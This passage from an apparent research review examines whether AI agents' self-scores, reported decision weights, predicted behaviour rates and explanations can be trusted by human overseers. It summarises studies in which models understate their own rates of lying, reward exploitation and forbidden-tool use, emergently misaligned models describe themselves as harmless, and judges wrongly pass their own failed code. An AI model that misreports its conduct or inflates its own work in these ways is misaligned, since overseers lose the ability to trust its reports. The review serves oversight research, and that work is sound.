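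This is weak evidence that the models' decisions didn't follow their ratings. The study had only 21 model runs, three for each model, and the analysis seems to compare totals for each run rather than individual cases. Suppose one model rates everyone harshly but sets a high threshold for granting care, while another rates generously and sets a low one. Each could follow its own ratings in every case, and the totals would still show no relationship. An overseer who sees only the scores doesn't know what threshold the agent used, and the human results suggest that the threshold matters. Physicians and psychologists gave similar ratings, but psychologists granted care more often, perhaps because most of them counted social and emotional needs among a person's "basic life needs".

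### Reported weights against recovered weights

A model's scores can be the same every time and match every choice it makes without describing what drove those choices. For example, an agent might pick a plan because it is faster, then give it a 9 for success. To test for this, researchers have to estimate how much each factor influenced the model's choices and compare those estimates with the model's reports.

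Plunkett and colleagues gave each of their 100 invented characters a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each decision differed on five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and +100. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned each character's preferences from 50 example choices.

To collect the reports, the researchers showed the models ten more pairs of options per character, each in a fresh conversation. The models had to consider which option the character would prefer, but report only how heavily they had weighed each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers averaged the ten reports for each character. Across all characters and attributes, the reported and recovered weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

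A correlation of 0.54 is well above zero but still allows many errors. If the weights were roughly bell-shaped, a model with that correlation would correctly report whether the character wanted more or less of something for about 68% of attributes. Some of the shortfall could come from error in the recovered weights, which were estimated from only 50 choices per character. But in GPT-4o the recovered weights correlated at 0.84 with the intended ones, so measuring them perfectly could have raised the 0.54 to about 0.64 at most.

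The random weights were meant to rule out guessing, but the models learned them imperfectly. Their choices might still have partly reflected common-sense preferences, such as liking high ceilings, which the models could have guessed. Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave the same reporting prompts to the original models, which hadn't been trained on the characters' choices. These models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' recovered weights, so guessing explains very little of the result.

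Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The training reports gave the intended weights. If the researchers had used the recovered weights instead, the models might have improved merely by learning to report the leftover common sense in their choices.

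A final experiment used 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. With the reporting training, the correlation between reported and recovered weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These untrained preferences matter more to an overseer, because an agent choosing between server plans will mostly use preferences that nobody deliberately gave it. The improvement shows that the training did more than help the models recite weights from earlier training. But common sense can shape both the choices and the reports here, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model has special knowledge of itself.

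### Newer models, and why this may not be introspection

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues, who include Plunkett, repeated the preference training on open models from the Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between recovered and intended weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, reported and recovered weights were negatively correlated after training, so a higher reported weight tended to go with a lower recovered one.

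With longer training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached the correlation of 0.83 mentioned earlier. In the Gemma 4 family, a 31-billion-parameter model also reported its preferences well, while a much smaller one did not. So the original result holds for some newer models, but an overseer can't assume that a model can report its weights just because it applies them consistently.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, because the models may have learned a description of their preferences alongside the preferences themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the experiment has strong controls against guessing but share this reservation. In their strict sense, introspection requires a model to have information unavailable from the prompt, form a representation of its own internal state, and report from that representation.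 They argue that accuracy can't establish this, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crossed a threshold could be right every time without monitoring anything.

Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each on a single character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. They then measured how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. This suggests that the accurate models used some of the same stored information for both tasks, which would be unlikely if their reports were produced completely separately from their choices.

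The difference matters to an overseer because a separate self-description can go out of date. If later training made the agent give more weight to speed, its choices would change, but that description might not. A report that drew on the same information as the choices would be more likely to stay accurate.

### One named reason or four scores

Freedman and Toni's study comes closer to a score table because it collected numbers as well as words. They presented their drug, policy and software choices to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight settings.

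In one version of the task, the model chose one of two options and named the most important attribute, in a line such as "A. Safety." In the other, the same model saw the same pair in a new conversation and scored each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive the difference was. This second prompt didn't ask for a choice or mention the earlier one. The researchers compared both the named attribute and the highest-scoring attribute on which the options differed with the driver their regression had identified. The named attribute matched the driver 61.0% of the time, and the highest-scoring one 61.3%.

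Results varied widely around the averages. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the driver found by the regression in 85.2% of policy decisions, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning did so in only 36.8% of software decisions. Reasoning improved the match for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3 on all three themes. For Ministral, the match was worse with reasoning on all three, but its reasoning and non-reasoning settings were separately trained versions of the model.

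At 61%, the named reasons probably did little better on average than a guess by someone who knew which option had won. Picking one of the four attributes at random would give 25%, which is too low a bar because a model that has just chosen A is unlikely to name an attribute on which A is worse, and A often leads on only one or two of the four. A fairer comparison is a model that names, at random, one of the attributes on which its chosen option leads. If Freedman and Toni drew the attribute levels evenly, a count of the possible pairs shows that this guess would find the main driver towards that option between 59% and 77% of the time, depending on how often the model chooses the option with more leads. The guess would always miss in the cases where the regression predicted the wrong option, about a fifth of the total, so its overall rate would be very roughly 50% to 60%.

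The scores did much better by comparison. The model that produced them had no record of the choice, and a random pick among the attributes on which the options differed would have identified the one that drove the choice only 35% of the time. But a scorer could get well above 35% just by knowing that efficacy usually matters a lot in a drug, so this result doesn't show that the model was reporting on itself.

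When the drugs had an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, models named it as their reason in at most 0.3% of cases and gave it the top score in at most 1.3%. The reports were therefore not arbitrary, but a model doesn't need self-knowledge to recognize that packaging symmetry shouldn't decide a patient's treatment.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the regression

Errors in the regression may explain about half of the mismatches between the reasons the model named and the driver the regression identified. The two differed in 39.0% of cases, and the regression predicted the wrong option in 19.6% of all cases. When it did, the driver it identified favored the option the model had not chosen, so even a perfectly honest report would probably have failed to match.

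Disagreement is more common in close calls. Freedman and Toni identified the driver of the option the model had chosen, then sorted the cases by how far the strongest contribution exceeded the second strongest. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the named reason differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, and the top score differed from it 55.3% of the time. In the quarter with the largest gaps, these figures fell to 11.0% and 18.8%. Part of this fall results from the test's design, since a large gap often means that only one attribute favoured the chosen option, which leaves little room for a wrong answer.

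The form of the regression seems to matter much less. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives. One let a two-step difference (low to high) count for more or less than twice a one-step difference, and the other estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. Both gave the same driver as the original regression in at least 92% of cases, and the match with the named reasons stayed between 60% and 61%.

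Even after these allowances, the reports sometimes missed what drove the choice. In the deletion test described earlier, when the regression's driver and the named reason differed, the driver affected more choices. The mismatch also appeared in a test with six attributes, in which models chose between plans for protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The named reason matched the driver 64.4% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B, both without reasoning. The top score matched it 60.0% and 43.3% of the time, respectively.

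In the four-attribute tests, Freedman and Toni created twelve versions of every problem by changing the order and repeating prompts. The top-scoring attribute was the same in 68.7% of pairs of versions, compared with 62.4% for the named reason. But the most common answer across the twelve versions matched what drove the choice about equally often, 56.4% of the time for the scores and 57.2% for the named reasons. The scores were steadier but no more faithful, so an overseer who finds that an agent's scores barely change between runs has learned little about whether they drove the choice.

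Attributes with the same level in both options could not have affected the choice, so they should have scored 0 for decisiveness. In three settings they almost always did. In three others they received a positive score about 88% of the time, averaging around 0.3, compared with around 0.6 for attributes that differed. The models in those three settings were apparently scoring how important an attribute is in general as well as how much it mattered in that choice. An agent might likewise give safety a high weight because safety is important, even when all its plans are equally safe.

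### How people compare

People don't reliably know their own decision weights either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often misreport why they acted as they did. More recent studies have found people more accurate. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found so far between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80, in a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues. GPT-4o's correlation was well below that before it was trained in how to report its weights, and close to it afterward.

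The comparison is loose because 0.80 is the best human result, not a typical one, and people in such studies report their own preferences, while the models were choosing for invented characters. The human figure also depends on how researchers measure the attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with what they rated highly. The two matched more closely when researchers measured an attribute by other participants' impressions of each model than when they used proxies for it.

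### From weights to whole plans

In both studies, the experimenters supplied the facts about each option, such as a ceiling height in feet or "safety: medium", and the model reported only how much weight it gave each one. Neither study asked a model to score a whole plan. In the server example, the agent also decides that B deserves a 9 for safety. An overseer therefore has to consider errors in both the scores and the weights, and these studies measured only errors in the weights.

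Their findings apply quite directly if the agent combines the scores itself, writing a table and then naming its choice. An agent that says it gave safety a weight of 0.3 could easily be wrong, particularly if nobody has trained it to report its weights. If code combines the scores using fixed weights, the overseer already knows those weights, and the evidence on repeated ratings is more relevant.

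Both studies also listed every attribute of the options, but an agent's score table may have no column for something that drove its choice, such as run time. Real score tables may therefore do worse than these results suggest. But the strongest agents of late 2026 may do better, because they are far more capable than GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini, and the larger models in these experiments generally reported more accurately.

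To run a rough version of the score-choice test on an actual agent, an overseer can have it score its plans several times, with the plans in a different order each time, and then choose among the same plans in a separate conversation without scoring them. A conflict between the scores and the choice is stronger evidence when the lead is larger. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the difference between the totals of A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the overseer learns almost nothing if the agent picks A when B's average lead is 0.2. If the agent still picks A when B leads by two points, something missing from the table probably drove the choice, and the overseer has good reason to look for it.

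## Does the report describe this model or AI models in general?

Suppose an overseer asks the server agent how often it skips the check that every customer record arrived safely, and it answers "about 5% of the time". Even if the logs also show 5%, the agent may be giving the rate for AI agents in general, which it could have learned in training, rather than describing its own behavior. An agent that skipped the check in 60% of its tasks might give the same answer.

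For a typical agent, it makes little difference whether the report describes that agent or AI models in general. If 19 out of 20 agents skip the check 5% of the time and the twentieth skips it 60% of the time, "5%" is right for 19 of them. But the overseer is asking mainly to find the twentieth, and the answers can't help with that if all 20 are the same.

The usual test is whether an outsider with the same information can predict the model equally well. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could learn with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever has not introspected, since anyone else could have read it. In their experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then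 judged whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

### Models that depart from the norm

Unusual models sometimes report that they are unusual. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on narrow sets of harmful examples. Such training is known to make models behave harmfully on unrelated topics too. The researchers asked each version 150 times whether it was more like a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the harmful system at least 96% of the time.

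The versions trained on insecure code, security data and legal data picked the well-behaved system every time. Yet for 65% to 97% of the test questions, depending on the version, at least one of ten answers counted as harmful. On a broader set of self-assessment questions, these three versions did score as somewhat more misaligned than the original model, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04, on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned.

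Even the correct reports may not come from introspection, because a model trained to act like a malicious character would probably describe itself as one too. These reports can still be useful to an overseer. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such self-descriptions change again when later training realigns the model. But an overseer who doesn't know how a model became unusual can't tell whether it will describe itself accurately.

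### Predicted rates against measured rates

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether ordinary models can predict their own behaviour. Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees, exploiting a scoring scheme, lying under pressure, misusing forbidden tools, and extreme scenarios involving blackmail or leaks. The other two measured how often an airline service agent broke company policy and how often it handed the customer to a human. The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice, with and without reasoning.

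Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often each model showed the relevant behavior in each condition. They also asked the model to predict these rates, for example by estimating how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model scored well if it predicted higher rates for the conditions where the behavior was more common, even if all its predictions were too low. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

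| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' average answer about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The model's direct self-reports were almost useless when it was given only a description. They improved when it was given the exact items, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well. The difference between the two results (+0.24 and +0.28) is small enough to be chance. This comparison is the most important in the study because both questions give the model the same information, but only one asks about the model itself.

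Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, which helps raise the correlation to +0.35. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of the other models, so a model's description of itself fitted the others almost as well as it fitted that model.

The models also showed no special insight when given their own records. When they saw their measured rates on other conditions, their predictions reached +0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same records. The three frontier models were no better at direct self-report than the smaller ones on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The estimated improvement was +0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement with scale remains possible.

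### How much there was to know

These low correlations would mean little if the measured rates were mostly noise. If a model gives in 30% of the time and researchers test it on 20 questions, the measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor could not match such measurements exactly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, which they call the noise ceiling. They excluded cases with a ceiling below about 0.71, the point at which noise accounts for half the variation in the measured rates. When the models could see the exact items, their self-predictions typically reached only 27% of the ceiling.

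The models might also have behaved so similarly that there was nothing individual to report. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 56%. This is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, since a model may be unable to report some of its stable quirks.

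The share ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for breaking airline policy. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so a generic answer contains nearly all the useful information. The airline agents differed much more in when they broke the rules, so self-knowledge could have added much more, but direct self-report reached only +0.01.

The two airline evaluations are also the closest to an agent choosing a plan, and they offer slight support for the view that a model's report describes that model in particular. When the models could see the test items, their predictions about themselves reached +0.11 for breaking policy and +0.22 for handing over to a human, compared with −0.09 and +0.02 for predictions about agents in general. But each evaluation had only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well (+0.24 and +0.21). The models also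 saw only the start of each task, so they had to predict a long conversation as well as their own behavior.

Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions made after seeing the items added a little to what the other models' behaviour could predict, with a partial correlation of +0.12. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items carefully, which would improve a prediction about any model.

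### What the word "you" changes

The models predicted less bad behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions were 0.15 (15 percentage points) lower for "you", or 0.09 lower when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, their predictions were higher for "you". Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

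A model's more flattering prediction about itself is sometimes more accurate than its prediction about agents in general. For exploiting a scoring scheme, the models' direct predictions about themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, asking about agents in general reduced the average understatement from 0.19 to 0.07, but the typical error was 0.27, compared with 0.25 for questions about "you". An overseer who asked about agents in general would therefore remove much of the bias but wouldn't get more accurate individual predictions.

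A follow-up test on the six smaller models suggests why the answers differ. When the question said "you", 72% of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question had a generic subject. Blandfort and Pawar think that "would you" prompts models to state a policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question prompts them to estimate a frequency. If the server agent gives a 0% chance that it will skip the check, it may be stating the rule it is supposed to follow.

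### Comparing models with one another

Those correlations compare one model's behaviour across situations, and general knowledge about AI can raise them. That knowledge can't help rank models against each other, because a generic description is the same for all of them. Contreras (2026) compared models with each other in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had mostly given models human personality tests, which may not suit them, so Contreras wrote 300 questions about things AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times.

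The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three judge models rated all the replies for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

The models described themselves differently from one another, and each model's description barely changed between repetitions. But the differences had little to do with behaviour. Averaged over the five traits, self-reports correlated at 0.09 with the human ratings, while the human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51. Self-reports matched human ratings best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be chance. For guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it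 slightly more guarded than average.

Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire format. Agree-or-disagree questions and scenario questions about the same behaviours produced unrelated rankings of the models, and all the replies came from only 20 prompts. Still, the study shows that an agent's self-description can be stable and distinctive without matching its behaviour.

Contreras also found a problem with using model judges to check self-reports. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant and appeared in one trait out of five. But if the difference is real, an overseer who checks an agent's self-scores only against another model's scores could find more agreement than a comparison with people's scores would show.

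### Explaining one decision

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from explanations of single decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models by having them choose between two answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explain each choice. Five predictor models then guessed, once without the explanation and once with it, how each model would answer a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including one of moral dilemmas.

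The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible 27.5-point improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, which had the largest drop, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. One reason may be that predictors without an explanation too often expected the answer to change, and any sensible account of the first answer could correct that.

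The remaining advantage was small but appeared in all five model families. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's included low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee had more education and had been there longer, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

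Explanations could also mislead. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading one. In a dilemma where four men would die if a car went straight and four women would die if it swerved, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. On the moral dilemmas, explanations improved predictions by only 6% on average, and some models' explanations made them worse. Choosing between a cheap plan and a safe one may be more like these dilemmas than like predicting heart disease. The models also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons.

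In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models improved considerably when trained to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour.

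They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other. Each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other learned to predict itself. Both models are small, and the product-choice experiments described earlier found accurate reports of learned preferences only in larger models, so this result doesn't rule out some self-knowledge in a frontier agent.

### Which task plan scoring resembles

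These results conflict less than they seem to. In both *Strangers to Themselves* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, most of the useful information in a self-report was also available from other models. The second study still found a small advantage for the model's own report, perhaps because explaining one decision is easier than predicting a rate. A model explaining a decision can see the case and has just answered it, whereas a rate depends on many situations it can't see.

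Blandfort and Pawar found some direct evidence that these are separate abilities. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its own next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new types of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and measured rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesize that the internal activity that produces a reply already contains the reply's features, while no single calculation contains a rate over many situations. They didn't look inside the models to test this. The reported decision weights in the previous section are a partial exception. General knowledge of AI could not have supplied those random preferences, but they concerned narrow types of choice.

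Scoring plans is mostly like explaining a single decision, because the model has the plans and criteria in view and chooses immediately after scoring them. The evidence from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is therefore more relevant to plan scoring than the correlation of +0.04, although scores written before a choice are not really explanations of that choice.

Some scores also depend on an unstated prediction of what the agent will do later. Plan B may deserve its 9 for safety only if the agent compares the two servers every day for a week. If the agent tends to skip such checks, the 9 is too high, and the evidence gives little reason to expect the agent to know that it skips them. Its logs would be a better guide to whether it does the checks. Without logs, the overseer could use the measured behaviour of similar models, which predicted a model's rates at +0.53 in Blandfort and Pawar's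 study. This would miss an agent that is unlike the others.

An overseer can apply the same kind of control to the score table by having a different model score the same plans without seeing the agent's scores or choice. Suppose the agent chooses the plan it scored highest 75% of the time, and the plan the other model scored highest 70% of the time. Only the extra five percentage points could reflect something particular to this agent, and even those could arise if it adjusted its scores to suit a choice it had already made. The other 70% could come from both models recognizing a good plan. This agreement may be enough for the overseer to judge the plan, but it does little to show whether this agent is unusual.

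## Does a model overrate plans because they are its own?

If a second model gives the server plans lower scores than the agent did, the agent may be overrating its own work, or it may understand the task better than the second model. Researchers have found two biases that could explain the overrating, and they require different remedies.

Self-preference bias is a judge model's undue favour for text that it or its model family wrote. It can appear even when the judge isn't told who wrote the text. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Researchers test for self-preference by comparing how a judge treats its own work and other models' work. To test for self-attribution bias, they keep the work the same and change only how the conversation presents it.

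### When the preference is justified

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions. The models that answered best also tended to judge best. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

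When that model was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs with one right answer each, the model's own answer is right in 95. If it prefers its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, 96% of its preferences for itself are justified, but it misses four of its five mistakes. An overseer who checked only how often an agent's high scores were deserved could get a reassuring figure for an agent that rarely notices its own bad plans.

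A model can miss a mistake in its own answer because it favours its own work, but it may also be unable to solve the problem, in which case it will struggle to judge other models' solutions too. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations. Where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, its bias is four percentage points.

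Across 16 models and nine datasets, difficulty in judging accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. For example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers to everyday requests 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more than for other models' inferior answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remaining bias on those requests grew with size, from about zero or below in the three smallest models to 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the models were older, so the remaining bias in a strong late-2026 agent could be larger than the average suggests.

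Some of that remaining bias may not be favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers on whether they were wrong, but didn't match the kind of mistake. If a model misreads a question the same way when answering and when judging, its wrong answer will look correct to it. Another model's wrong answer may rest on a different mistake that the judge can spot more easily. For an overseer this is hardly better than favouritism, because the agent would still be worst at finding the flaws in its own plans.

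### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models scored the answers. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They showed each model such pairs in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

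Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. An overseer therefore can't tell even the direction of an agent's bias without testing that agent.

Newer models gave a more uniform result in a medical study. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three places.

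Physicians had not yet rated the answers, so it is unclear how much of this is bias. A model that gives the most weight to good sources will probably cite many of them and then score answers that cite them highly. It would rank its own answers highly because it wrote them to the same standards it grades by, and those standards might be reasonable.

The scores and rankings sometimes gave opposite results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It apparently gave low scores in general, but less so to its own answers. An agent that scores its plans lower than a second model does may therefore still favour them. To find out, the overseer also needs the agent's scores for plans it didn't write.

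### Criteria that a program can check

Precise criteria might seem to leave little room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas or a test that a piece of code must pass. They took the requirements that an output had failed and measured how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. They then computed a ratio for each of twelve judges:

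overestimation ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, because a judge may favour its relatives too. On writing instructions, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, it was significantly above 1 for eight. These are six of the twelve results on code:

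| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The ratio measures favouritism, but an overseer deciding whether to rely on a self-check needs the false-pass rate itself. A judge that wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would have the same ratio as GPT-5, 20, and its self-checks would still be excellent. GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures, but it wrongly passed more than a third of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed the same share of its own, yet its ratio is only 1.71 because it also passed many of the other models' failures.

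GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall as a judge, but that figure obscures that it caught its own failures less reliably than other models'. Its own code passed about 94% of the tests, so false passes made up only about 2% of its verdicts on that code. If it also recognizes every test its code passes, a favourable verdict lowers the chance of a failure from 5.8% to about 2.3%. The chance would have fallen to about 0.1% if GPT-5 had caught its own failures as reliably as it caught other models'.

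A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak model's. Pombal and colleagues checked this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as Claude's. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 may have overlooked its own errors because it repeated the mistake when judging the code.

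Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs side by side than when they assessed each one separately, perhaps because judges recognize their own work more easily in a direct comparison. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. The bias persisted partly because the judges shared some errors. On tests that every program had failed, they agreed with one another more than chance would predict, which means they tended to pass the same failures.

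When a side-by-side comparison is unavoidable, judging each criterion separately can help. Yang and colleagues had biased judges pick the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and chose the answer that won on a majority of them. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Studies seem to disagree on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce the overestimation ratio on writing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. These findings could both hold if reasoning leads a judge to pass fewer of its own failures but reduces its errors on other models' work by a larger proportion, which would raise the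 ratio.

### The same action as someone else's and as the model's own

Those studies compared different pieces of work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating in the same message. In the previous-turn version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for the rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single reply.

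In one test, models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a failing patch would outscore a working one in about 1% of pairs. When the model was rating its own turn, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version, which raises that share to about 8% and 11%.

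The drop occurred because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. The 0.99 figure may be unusually high, however. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the judges also saw the code without any sign that it was their own, and GPT-5 still missed 38% of its own failures, although on a different kind of programming task.

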